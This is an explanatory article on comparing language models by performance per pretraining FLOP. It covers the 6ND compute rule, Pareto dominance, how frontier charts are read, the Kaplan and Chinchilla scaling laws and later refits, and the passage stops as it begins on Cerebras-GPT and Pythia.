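# Comparing Pretrained Models by Performance per Pretraining FLOP: How Compute Pareto Frontiers Are Built and Read

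## What pretraining compute is and how a frontier is drawn

A compute Pareto frontier is a line on a chart that plots AI models' performance against the amount of computation used to train them. The line runs through the models that no other model outperforms with less computation. Developers of large language models use such charts to choose between training methods, and outside researchers use them to estimate how quickly the field is getting better performance from the same amount of computation. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and the idea applies wherever improving one thing usually means giving up some of another.

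### Pretraining and base models

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Small models have a few hundred million parameters and the largest have more than a trillion. Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet gone through the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn it into an assistant. These later stages can raise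 test scores a great deal with little extra computation, so comparisons of pretraining normally use base models.

Researchers write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for the training compute.

### Loss, bits per byte and benchmark scores

The most direct measure of a base model is its loss on held-out text, meaning text that the developers kept out of the training data. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, take the natural logarithm, average over the whole text and reverse the sign:

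L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the test text. Lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the true next token a probability of 100 per cent would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 per cent for the true next token.

Loss per token has an awkward property. Tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of pieces, and a long piece is harder to guess than a short one, so two models with different tokenizers have losses in different units. The usual remedy is to spread the loss over the bytes of the text instead. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

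bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × L ÷ ln 2

The correction can be large. In *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest to train very small models, the average token covers about 2.4 bytes with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and about 3.7 bytes with a vocabulary of 8,192. Two models with the same loss of 2.5 nats per token would then score 1.50 and 0.97 bits per byte, so the second would predict text much better. Researchers disagree on whether the conversion makes such comparisons fair. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) calls the widespread belief that bits per byte does not depend on the tokenizer a myth. Comparing models that share one tokenizer avoids the question.

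A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, usually given as a percentage. It is easier to interpret than loss, but it has a floor and a ceiling. Random guessing among four options scores about 25%, and the maximum is 100%.

A lower loss also does not guarantee a better benchmark score. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols and tested them on 36 tasks of predicting chemical properties. In one experiment, they froze a single model at successive points in training and trained a simple linear predictor on top. The model's loss kept falling during training, but lower loss tended to go with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks. The model had only 4.87 million parameters and went over its data four times, so the figure does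 not carry over to large language models. The result is still a good reason to check what a frontier's vertical axis measures, since the models on a loss frontier can differ from those on a benchmark score frontier.

### Counting the arithmetic

One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these over the whole run (a count, never a speed). Counting them exactly requires the full design of the network, but a shortcut needs only two numbers, which many developers publish:

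C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) introduced the shortcut. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Nearly all the parameters of a transformer, the standard design for language models, are weights in large matrices. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the network multiplies each weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, for a total of two operations.

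The backward pass works out how each weight should change, using two calculations that are each the same size as the forward one. The first carries the error signal back through the weight to the previous layer. The second finds how the error depends on the weight itself. *MoRE* (2026) counts two operations per weight for each calculation, so the backward pass takes four, and adding the forward pass's two makes six. Multiplying by N weights and D tokens gives the rule of 6ND FLOPs. For example, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 7×10⁹ × 2×10¹² = 8.4×10²² FLOPs.

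Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples from several real but unnamed models. One has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using about 1.3×10²³ FLOPs. Another is more than four times as large, with 2.6 billion parameters, but was trained on only about 10 trillion tokens and used about 1.5×10²³ FLOPs.

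The rule leaves out operations that involve no stored weight. The largest group comes from attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention adds about 6nd operations per token in each layer, where n is the number of tokens the model reads at once and d is the width of the network. A standard layer has about 12d² weights, each requiring six operations per token. The ratio of omitted to included operations is therefore about n/(12d), which is small when the network is wide and the text is short.

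Apertus 70B, an open model from a Swiss group led by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, shows the size of the error on a large model. For its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6.3×10²⁴ FLOPs. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.74×10²⁴, which is 7 per cent higher, using a script that adds up the major operations one by one at a text length of 4,096 tokens.

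Attention explains the gap. With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the script's attention terms come to about 4.8×10²³ FLOPs over the run, slightly more than the difference. The script counts every pair of tokens in the text, but Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, point out that a model needs only half of those pairs if each token attends only to earlier ones. Counting half the pairs, Apertus took about 6.5×10²⁴ FLOPs and the rule's estimate is 3 per cent too low. Neither error would be visible on a chart that spans several factors of ten.

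The rule is less safe at the small end:

- Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared a detailed count with 6ND for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and found ratios from 0.99 to 1.10.
- In the models of Porian and colleagues, which run from 5 million to 900 million parameters, attention adds between 10 and 21 per cent.
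- *Don't be lazy* (2025) includes an unusually thin and deep network, 63 layers of width 256. It has 49.8 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables and 1.5 billion training tokens. The rule gives about 4.5×10¹⁷ FLOPs on those parameters, and the detailed count is 1.25×10¹⁸, nearly three times as much.

The last case also shows that N can depend heavily on which parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out those that translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers. This makes little difference in a large model but a great deal in a small one. In the smallest model of Porian and colleagues, leaving out the final layer, which turns the network's numbers back into token probabilities, removes 93.5 per cent of N, compared with about 8 per cent in their largest. A frontier that mixes the two conventions would misplace its small models.

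The rule underestimates compute for long texts at any model size. A final training stage extends Apertus's context to 65,536 tokens. For tokens trained at that length, attention would add about 60 per cent to the rule's figure, even with the halved count.

Some developers publish neither N nor D. An outsider can then estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. The European Commission's example is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the training compute was about 6.5×10²³ FLOPs. If the true utilisation were 35 per cent, the estimate would fall by 30 per cent. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within a margin of 30 per cent, which is a reasonable guide to how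 precisely an outsider can place a model on the horizontal axis.

### Active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, N in the rule has to mean active parameters. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describe the design. An ordinary ("dense") transformer passes every token through the same feed-forward block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with a pool of separate ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The rest do no work for that token. If a model has E experts of equal size and the router picks K of them, then

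total parameters = shared parameters + E × parameters per expert

active parameters = shared parameters + K × parameters per expert

Every token uses the shared part, which includes attention and the vocabulary tables. A token routed to 4 of 128 experts therefore uses about 3 per cent of the experts but a larger fraction of the whole model.

Using the wrong parameter count can shift a model far along the compute axis. Mixtral-8x7B has 47 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Using the total in the rule would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 3.6.

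Active parameters determine how much arithmetic training requires, but not all of the time and money it takes. In early tests by Tao and colleagues, training slowed as they added experts, even though the useful work per token stayed nearly fixed. The computers still had to store all the experts, keep copies of them in sync and update them. Mixture-of-experts models therefore look somewhat better on a frontier drawn in FLOPs than on one drawn in money or chip-hours.

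### Dominance, with five invented models

One model dominates another if it uses no more compute, performs at least as well, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates. Liu, Sun and colleagues argued for this kind of comparison in *Towards Efficient NLP* (2021), saying that ranking by accuracy alone is unfair to models built to be efficient. They counted the FLOPs used to run a model, but the same reasoning applies to training.

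The five models below are made up, and their compute follows from 6ND.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8×10²² | 45 | yes |
| B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10²² | 58 | yes |
| C | 7 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10²³ | 64 | no |
| D | 13 billion | 5 trillion | 3.9×10²³ | 65 | yes |
| E | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.15×10²⁴ | 71 | yes |

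Published comparisons often group models by size. In a table of 7-billion-parameter models, C would look better than B because it scores six points higher, but the table would not show that C used seven and a half times the compute. When scores are plotted against compute, D dominates C because it scores one point higher with about 60 per cent of the FLOPs. B is on the frontier despite scoring lower than C, because no model trained with less compute does as well.

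C can still be a reasonable choice, because the chart counts only training compute. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about half as much compute to run as one with 13 billion, which is the usual reason for training a small model for so long.

Whether a model is on the frontier also depends only on how it compares with the other models on the chart. If a sixth developer reached a score of 64 with 1.26×10²³ FLOPs, its model would join A, B, D and E on the frontier. The line between B and D would then bulge upwards, and every model below it would look worse than before.

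### Reading the chart in two directions

A vertical reading compares scores at a fixed compute budget. At C's budget of 6.3×10²³ FLOPs, a line joining D to E gives an estimated achievable score of about 67.7. C scored 64, about 3.7 points lower. Liu and colleagues rank entries to their benchmark this way, scoring each by its average vertical distance from a curve drawn through twelve versions of a baseline model.

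A horizontal reading holds the score fixed and compares compute. C scores 64, which is six-sevenths of the way from B's score of 58 to D's score of 65. On a logarithmic scale, six-sevenths of the way from B's compute of 8.4×10²² FLOPs to D's 3.9×10²³ is about 3.1×10²³. Training C took 6.3×10²³ FLOPs, about twice as much.

The horizontal reading gives the compute multiplier, which is the compute a baseline would need to reach a model's performance, divided by the compute that model used. For C, measured against the frontier, it is 3.1/6.3, or about 0.5. The sixth developer's model has a multiplier of about 2.5 against the original frontier. Papers also call it compute efficiency or efficiency leverage. The multiplier is useful because it has the same meaning on every benchmark, whereas a gap of 3.7 points may be large on one test and very small on another.

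However, small errors in the score can change the multiplier substantially. Between B and D the frontier rises about 10.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so each extra point takes about 25 per cent more compute. If C's true score were 63, it would have used 2.5 times the compute it needed; if it were 65, 1.6 times. Errors of one point either way are common on benchmarks with a few hundred questions, and they change the multiplier more where the frontier is flatter.

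C's status as a dominated model could change just as easily. If C scored 66, it would join the frontier, although a line drawn directly from D to E reaches 66 at about 4.7×10²³ FLOPs, a quarter less than C used.

### The axis and the line

Charts almost always show compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. One reason is that the five models span a factor of 64 in compute, so an ordinary axis would squeeze A and B into the leftmost 8 per cent of the chart. The better reason is that improvement tends to depend on the ratio by which compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when compute is used efficiently, loss is proportional to C raised to the power −0.05. Each doubling of compute then cuts loss by about 3.4 per cent, whether the starting point is 10¹⁸ or 10²² FLOPs.

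Three common ways of drawing the frontier give different results for the same five models. The fitted curve here is a straight line in log compute, fit by least squares to models A, B, D and E.

| Way of drawing the line | Score at C's compute | Compute at C's score | Compute C used, relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 65 | 3.9×10²³ | 1.6 times |
| Joined points | 67.7 | 3.1×10²³ | 2.0 times |
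| Fitted curve | about 68 | 3.2×10²³ | 1.9 times |

A staircase stays level from each frontier model until the next one, then jumps. It is based only on models that have been trained, so its value at C's budget is D's 65, the best score anyone has shown within that budget. It therefore understates what was possible wherever models are far apart.

Joining the points assumes that a developer could have trained a model with an intermediate amount of compute and got performance that falls on the line. This assumption is fair when the neighbouring models come from one recipe in several sizes, but weaker when they come from different companies with different data.

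A fitted curve reduces the effect of luck in single results and can extend past the last model, so it is the usual choice for prediction. But it can pass above or below the actual models (the line here runs about two points below B), and the analyst has to choose its shape. This straight line would exceed the maximum score of 100 beyond about 1.2×10²⁶ FLOPs, so analysts often fit an S-shaped curve to benchmark scores instead. Loss has no such ceiling, but its frontier can bend too. Hoffmann and colleagues got different lines from the first, middle and last thirds of their frontier points, so a line fitted only to small models would have predicted the large ones poorly.

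### Why developers draw it

Compute is one of the main costs of building a model, and a developer usually knows the budget before settling the design. As Pearce and Song (2024) note in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, C = 6ND implies a direct trade between parameters (N) and tokens (D). For example, a budget of 6.3×10²³ FLOPs could train a model with 13 billion parameters on 8.1 trillion tokens, or one with 32 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens. Some of these splits give a lower loss than others. Comparing models at equal size or equal token count holds one of these quantities fixed and hides the effect of trading it for the other.

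The second reason is that a recipe that does best on small runs may not do best on large ones. A developer can try many recipes (combinations of data, network design and training settings) on small runs but usually only one on a large run, so it has to choose that one from the small-run results. Suppose a new recipe has a compute multiplier of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the multiplier shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. The multiplier is then about 1.1 at 10²² FLOPs and 0.84 at 10²³, where the developer would have done better to keep the old recipe.

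## Chinchilla: the frontier inside one training recipe

The simplest compute frontier comes from models trained with the same data, network design and training settings, varying only the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. For each compute budget, some split between N and D gives the lowest loss, and the frontier is that lowest loss at each budget. OpenAI researchers measured this frontier in 2020, and DeepMind researchers did so again in 2022. Both groups used Transformers and ordinary text, but they gave very different advice on how to divide a larger budget between N and D.

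### Kaplan's advice: put new compute into size

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out the vocabulary tables. They described the best split with two power laws:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a developer following these laws would make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Under the laws, a large model needed fewer tokens than a small one to reach the same loss, so training a very large model and stopping long before its loss levelled off used the least compute to reach a low loss.

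This advice influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens, or 1.1 per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about 0.5 per parameter.

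### The lower envelope of training curves

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, from DeepMind, used three methods to estimate the best split of a compute budget between model size and training tokens. It drew on more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

One way starts from the training curves. Each run traces a curve on a chart of loss against compute, with loss falling as the run uses more compute. Small models improve fastest at first and then flatten out, and the curves of larger models pass below theirs. The lower edge of all the curves is the envelope. No run gets below it, so it is the compute Pareto frontier of these runs.

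To turn the envelope into a rule for N and D, Hoffmann and colleagues took 1,500 compute budgets, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For each budget, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed so far. They fitted power laws to these points and got N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50. With ten times the compute, both the model and its training data should grow by a factor of about 3.2.

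### Why a mid-run checkpoint misstates the frontier

The envelope method can mislead because of the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The learning rate usually rises during a short warmup and then decays, often along half a cosine wave, to a tenth of its peak or to zero. Large steps make quick progress but keep the parameters bouncing around good values. The small steps at the end let them settle, which lowers the loss further.

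Suppose a researcher saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, a quarter of the way through a run. With a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak, the learning rate at that point is still about 87 per cent of its peak. A run planned to stop there would have completed its decay and reached a lower loss with the same compute. Checkpoints plotted as if they were finished models therefore lie above the frontier that planned runs would trace, and comparing one recipe's checkpoints with another's finished models favours the finished models.

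Hoffmann and colleagues dealt with this by training each model size four times, with schedules that differed in length by a factor of up to 16. All the points they selected for the envelope came from the last 15 per cent of a run. They also found that a schedule more than 25 per cent longer than the run clearly raised the final loss.

Kaplan and colleagues' standard learning-rate schedule lasted about 131 billion tokens, regardless of model size. Losses measured early in such a run understate what a model can learn from a small amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this contributed to the earlier conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

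### IsoFLOP profiles

Another method avoids mid-run checkpoints altogether. It compares finished models that all used the same compute, and works as follows:

1. Fix a budget C.
2. Train models of several sizes N, giving each one D = C/(6N) tokens and a learning-rate schedule of matching length.
3. Plot final loss against log N. The points form a valley, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest have seen too few tokens.
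4. Fit a parabola, L = p(log N)² + q log N + r. Its lowest point, at log N = −q/(2p), gives the best size for that budget.
5. Repeat for other budgets, and fit a straight line through the best sizes on logarithmic axes. The slope of the line is the exponent for N.

DeepMind used nine budgets from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOPs. The exponents were 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D, almost the same as those from the envelope.

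### The fitted surface and the frontier formula

The remaining method fits a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the three terms. E is the irreducible loss, which exists because earlier words rarely determine the next one completely. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. The published fit was

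L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The best split follows from calculus. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) writes out the same steps for models trained on molecules. Replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss at a fixed budget depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(C/6)^(−β)·N^β

Differentiate with respect to N, set the result to zero and multiply through by N. The best split satisfies

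α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

In words, at the best split a 1 per cent increase in parameters would lower the loss by as much as a 1 per cent increase in tokens. If one of them helped more, the developer could move compute towards it and do better. Solving for N and D gives

N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponent for N depends only on the ratio of α to β. If the two are equal, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

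The frontier comes from putting N* and D* back into the surface. The condition for the best split makes the data term α/β times as large as the parameter term, so the two add up to (1 + α/β)·A/N*^α. Substituting for N* gives

L*(C) = E + K·C^(−αβ/(α+β))

where K = (1 + α/β)·A·G^(−α)·6^(αβ/(α+β)). Kaplan's frontier was a pure power law and would fall towards zero, whereas this one levels off at E. With the published constants the exponent is about −0.155, so ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss that lies above E.

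The published surface gives an exponent of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D, slightly more weight on data than the other two methods.

The formula also treats every training token as new. Lovelace and colleagues tested cases where text is scarce and a model has to go over it repeatedly. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2×10¹⁹ FLOPs, the Chinchilla formula gave a model of 700 million parameters trained for 10 passes over the data. Adding a penalty for repetition that grows with model size changed the result to 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. When they trained both models, the larger reached a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller 20.4 (perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better).

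### The test: Chinchilla against Gopher

The DeepMind team first tested its result at 10²¹ FLOPs. It trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to the best size estimated from the envelope, and a 4.7-billion-parameter model, close to the size predicted by Kaplan's law. The smaller model had the lower final loss.

DeepMind ran its large test at Gopher's training budget of 5.76×10²³ FLOPs. The best model size for this budget was 67 billion parameters according to the envelope, 63 billion according to the isoFLOP profiles and 40 billion according to the surface, all far below Gopher's 280 billion. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

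| Benchmark (accuracy, %) | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 77.4 | 74.5 |

Chinchilla also had lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text from different sources. In the previous section's terms, Chinchilla dominates Gopher if the two used equal compute. The rule 6ND gives 5.9×10²³ FLOPs for Chinchilla and 5.0×10²³ for Gopher, while a more detailed count gives 6.3×10²³ for Gopher. The budgets are therefore equal within counting error. Chinchilla is also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it takes much less compute to run.

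The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but it does not isolate the effect of how compute was split between model size and training data. Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam, a modified tokenizer and a slightly different data mix. In DeepMind's smaller experiments, AdamW alone lowered the loss. Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text, which raises the chance that its training data included some test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at this scale and none at intermediate scales.

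Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb, although many developers now train far beyond it.

### Where the gap with Kaplan came from

DeepMind's result showed that Kaplan's law gave poor advice, but the explanation based on learning-rate decay remained untested. Porian and colleagues tested it in 2024. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. They used isoFLOP profiles with budgets from about 10¹⁶ to 2.6×10¹⁹ FLOPs. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text:

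| Set-up | Exponent for N | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The starting value is higher than Kaplan's published exponent of 0.73 because the published exponent includes a correction for batch size, the number of tokens processed before each update. Kaplan's uncorrected exponent was 0.88. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they used their tuned settings to imitate the correction.

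Kaplan and colleagues left the final layer out of both N and C, which lowers both values by a larger fraction for small models than for large ones. On logarithmic axes, this widens the ranges of N and C by the same distance. If the slope of the best N against C is below 1, it moves closer to 1, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. Pearce and Song independently found the same cause.

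Kaplan's learning-rate warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, the best number of tokens for the whole run would have been close to that or lower, so small models had to train longer than was otherwise best to get past the warmup. This inflated the best token count at small budgets, which made it seem to grow more slowly with compute and the best model size more quickly. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

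Kaplan's small runs had almost no learning-rate decay, since the best run lengths at these budgets were under 10 billion tokens, by which point the rate had fallen by less than 1.5 per cent. Matching the decay to each run's length still changed the best split of compute between parameters and tokens only slightly, moving the exponent from 0.602 to 0.571.

With Kaplan's batch size of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models received only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues instead tuned the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size. The exponent for how the best model size grows with compute then fell to 0.497. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, the new law predicted a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's.

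The last set-up used a constant learning rate with no decay, so DeepMind's split between parameters and tokens does not depend on decay. But decay did lower the loss along the frontier, by more as compute increased. Checkpoints from constant-rate runs can therefore give the right split while overstating the loss achievable at every budget.

These experiments were much smaller than DeepMind's, and each of Kaplan's errors shrinks as models grow, because a fixed warmup is a small part of a long run and the last layer is a small part of a large model. The errors did lasting damage because developers extrapolated the small-run trend to models hundreds of times larger.

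### Refitting the surface

The surface fit had its own problem, because it gave a smaller best model than the other two methods and DeepMind reported an interval of just 0.454 to 0.455 for its N exponent. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the fit without access to the original data. They recovered the runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading N and C from each point's position and the loss from its colour. After they dropped five runs with unusually high losses, 240 points remained.

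The table compares their constants with DeepMind's more precise values, which they found in the original paper's source files. The last four rows follow from the formulas above.

| Quantity | DeepMind's fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293.2) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
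| Exponent for N | 0.46 | 0.513 (0.018) |
| Exponent of the frontier | −0.155 | −0.178 |
| Best N at Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best D at Gopher's budget | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter at that budget | 59 | 18 |

The refit is consistent with the envelope, the isoFLOP profiles and the model DeepMind trained. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original surface implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while their refit implies about 20.

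They traced the faulty fit to two causes. The paper's main text rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best constants. A lead author of the original paper confirmed the second cause.

The early stop also explains why DeepMind's interval was so narrow. DeepMind estimated its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on many random resamples of the runs and measuring how much the answer varies. If every repeat stops soon after it starts, the answers barely differ. The refit used 240 runs, and its 80 per cent interval was about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider than DeepMind's. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so DeepMind would have needed 2,500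 times as many runs, or about 600,000, to get an interval that narrow, and it probably had fewer than 500.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a later refit to 115 points recovered from the original figure, which gave an interval of nearly the same width, about 0.045. The narrow interval reappeared when every resampled fit started from the constants of the finished fit.

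The refit also changes the estimated compute needed to reach a given loss. On the new surface, Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give a loss of about 2.00. The best split between parameters and tokens would reach that loss with about 2.5×10²³ FLOPs, half of Gopher's compute as estimated by the 6ND rule. Gopher's compute multiplier against this frontier is therefore about 0.5.

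Near Gopher's budget, lowering the loss by 0.01 takes about 45 per cent more compute on the refitted frontier and about 34 per cent more on the original one. Much of the difference comes from the estimates of E, the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. Each further improvement takes more compute as the frontier nears this floor, and the data do not determine the floor precisely.

### A flat valley and a biased parabola

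The exponents are hard to measure partly because the isoFLOP curve is shallow near its minimum. The refitted surface gives these losses for a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs. The last column shows how much of the budget the best split would save at the same loss.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 238 billion | 340 | 2.365 | 48% |
| 1.4 billion | 119 billion | 85 | 2.320 | 15% |
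| 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 21 | 2.306 | 0% |
| 5.6 billion | 30 billion | 5 | 2.321 | 16% |
| 11.2 billion | 15 billion | 1.3 | 2.368 | 49% |

Choosing a model half or twice the best size raises the loss by only about 0.015, so a developer who misses by that much gives up little performance. Such small differences also make the best size hard to locate, because variation between otherwise identical runs can obscure them. The lowest loss a recipe can reach with a given amount of compute is therefore easier to measure than the model size that reaches it.

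IsoFLOP fits can also be wrong even when the losses are measured exactly. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fitted parabolas to noise-free losses generated from known surfaces. When α and β differ, the loss curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than the other, so the parabola's minimum is in the wrong place. On DeepMind's published surface, fitting model sizes from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum underestimated the best token count at 10²⁴ FLOPs by 5.1 per cent. With sizes from half to twice the optimum, the error was 0.3 per cent. For either range, the percentage error is the same at every compute budget, so the fit gives the correct scaling exponent but the wrong coefficient.

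The exponent is distorted when the range of models is off-centre by an amount that changes with the budget. This can happen because researchers have to guess where the minimum lies before training, and the error in their guess can change as budgets grow. Czech and colleagues found signs of this in the published curves for Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model.

They estimated the cost of using the parabola method for Llama 3 405B, which took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOPs to train. On points recovered from Meta's chart, the method gave a best token count about 60 per cent higher than a direct fit of the surface did. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5 per cent of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. After they removed off-centre points and budgets whose curves were too flat to show a clear minimum, the two methods gave nearly the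 same result. On the Chinchilla data, the same cleaning reduced the estimated waste from 37.9 to 12.5 per cent.

To fix this, they fit the surface directly, with a simpler search. For any trial values of α and β, ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B, so the program searches over two numbers instead of five. In simulations with an even valley and well-centred models, where parabolas have no bias, the exponents from parabola fits still had about eight times the variance of those from surface fits.

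These estimates of waste assume that the surface formula is correct, and the fitted exponent also depends on which runs are included. In a check of their software, Czech and colleagues fitted 217 Chinchilla runs, all below 10²¹ FLOPs, and got an exponent for N of about 0.56 to 0.57, roughly three standard errors above the 0.513 that Besiroglu and colleagues found. A higher exponent from lower-compute runs is consistent with DeepMind's observation that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute. If so, no single exponent describes the whole range, and the standard error of any one fit understates the uncertainty in extrapolating it.

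### Using the envelope to check isoFLOP estimates

Each method has its own weaknesses, so one can be used to check another. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *More Than Seeing*, a study of models that learn from text and images together. To find out whether seeing images changes how well a model learns text, they trained mixture-of-experts models in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. They trained two versions of each size, one with the images and one with blank padding in their place.

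They drew the frontier for text by fitting the envelope with a curve of the same form as L*(C), a constant plus a power of compute. The versions with and without images gave nearly identical curves, both with an exponent of −0.198, and floors of 1.829 and 1.831. The best splits also matched closely. IsoFLOP profiles gave exponents for N of 0.649 with images and 0.645 without, and the envelope gave 0.578 for both.

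Images leave the text frontier almost unchanged under either method. The exponent is less certain, because changing the method moved it by about 0.07, many times more than removing the images did. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, that difference changes the recommended model size by a factor of about 1.6. Wu and colleagues describe the comparison as "a sensitivity check, not independent validation", since both methods used the same runs. Both also use losses measured partway through training, so a distortion from the learning-rate schedule could affect both estimates.

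## Cerebras-GPT and Pythia: models trained past the compute-optimal point

DeepMind released neither Chinchilla nor its training text, so outside researchers could not check the rule of 20 tokens per parameter on the original models. Two open model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, let them check it on other models. Their developers trained both on the Pile but split compute between parameters and tokens very differently. That choice accounts for most of the gap between the two families on a chart of loss against compute.

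### One corpus, two ways of spending compute

*Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models from the AI chip maker Cerebras Systems, ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Cerebras followed DeepMind's rule and trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, from 2.2 billion tokens for the smallest to 257 billion for the largest.

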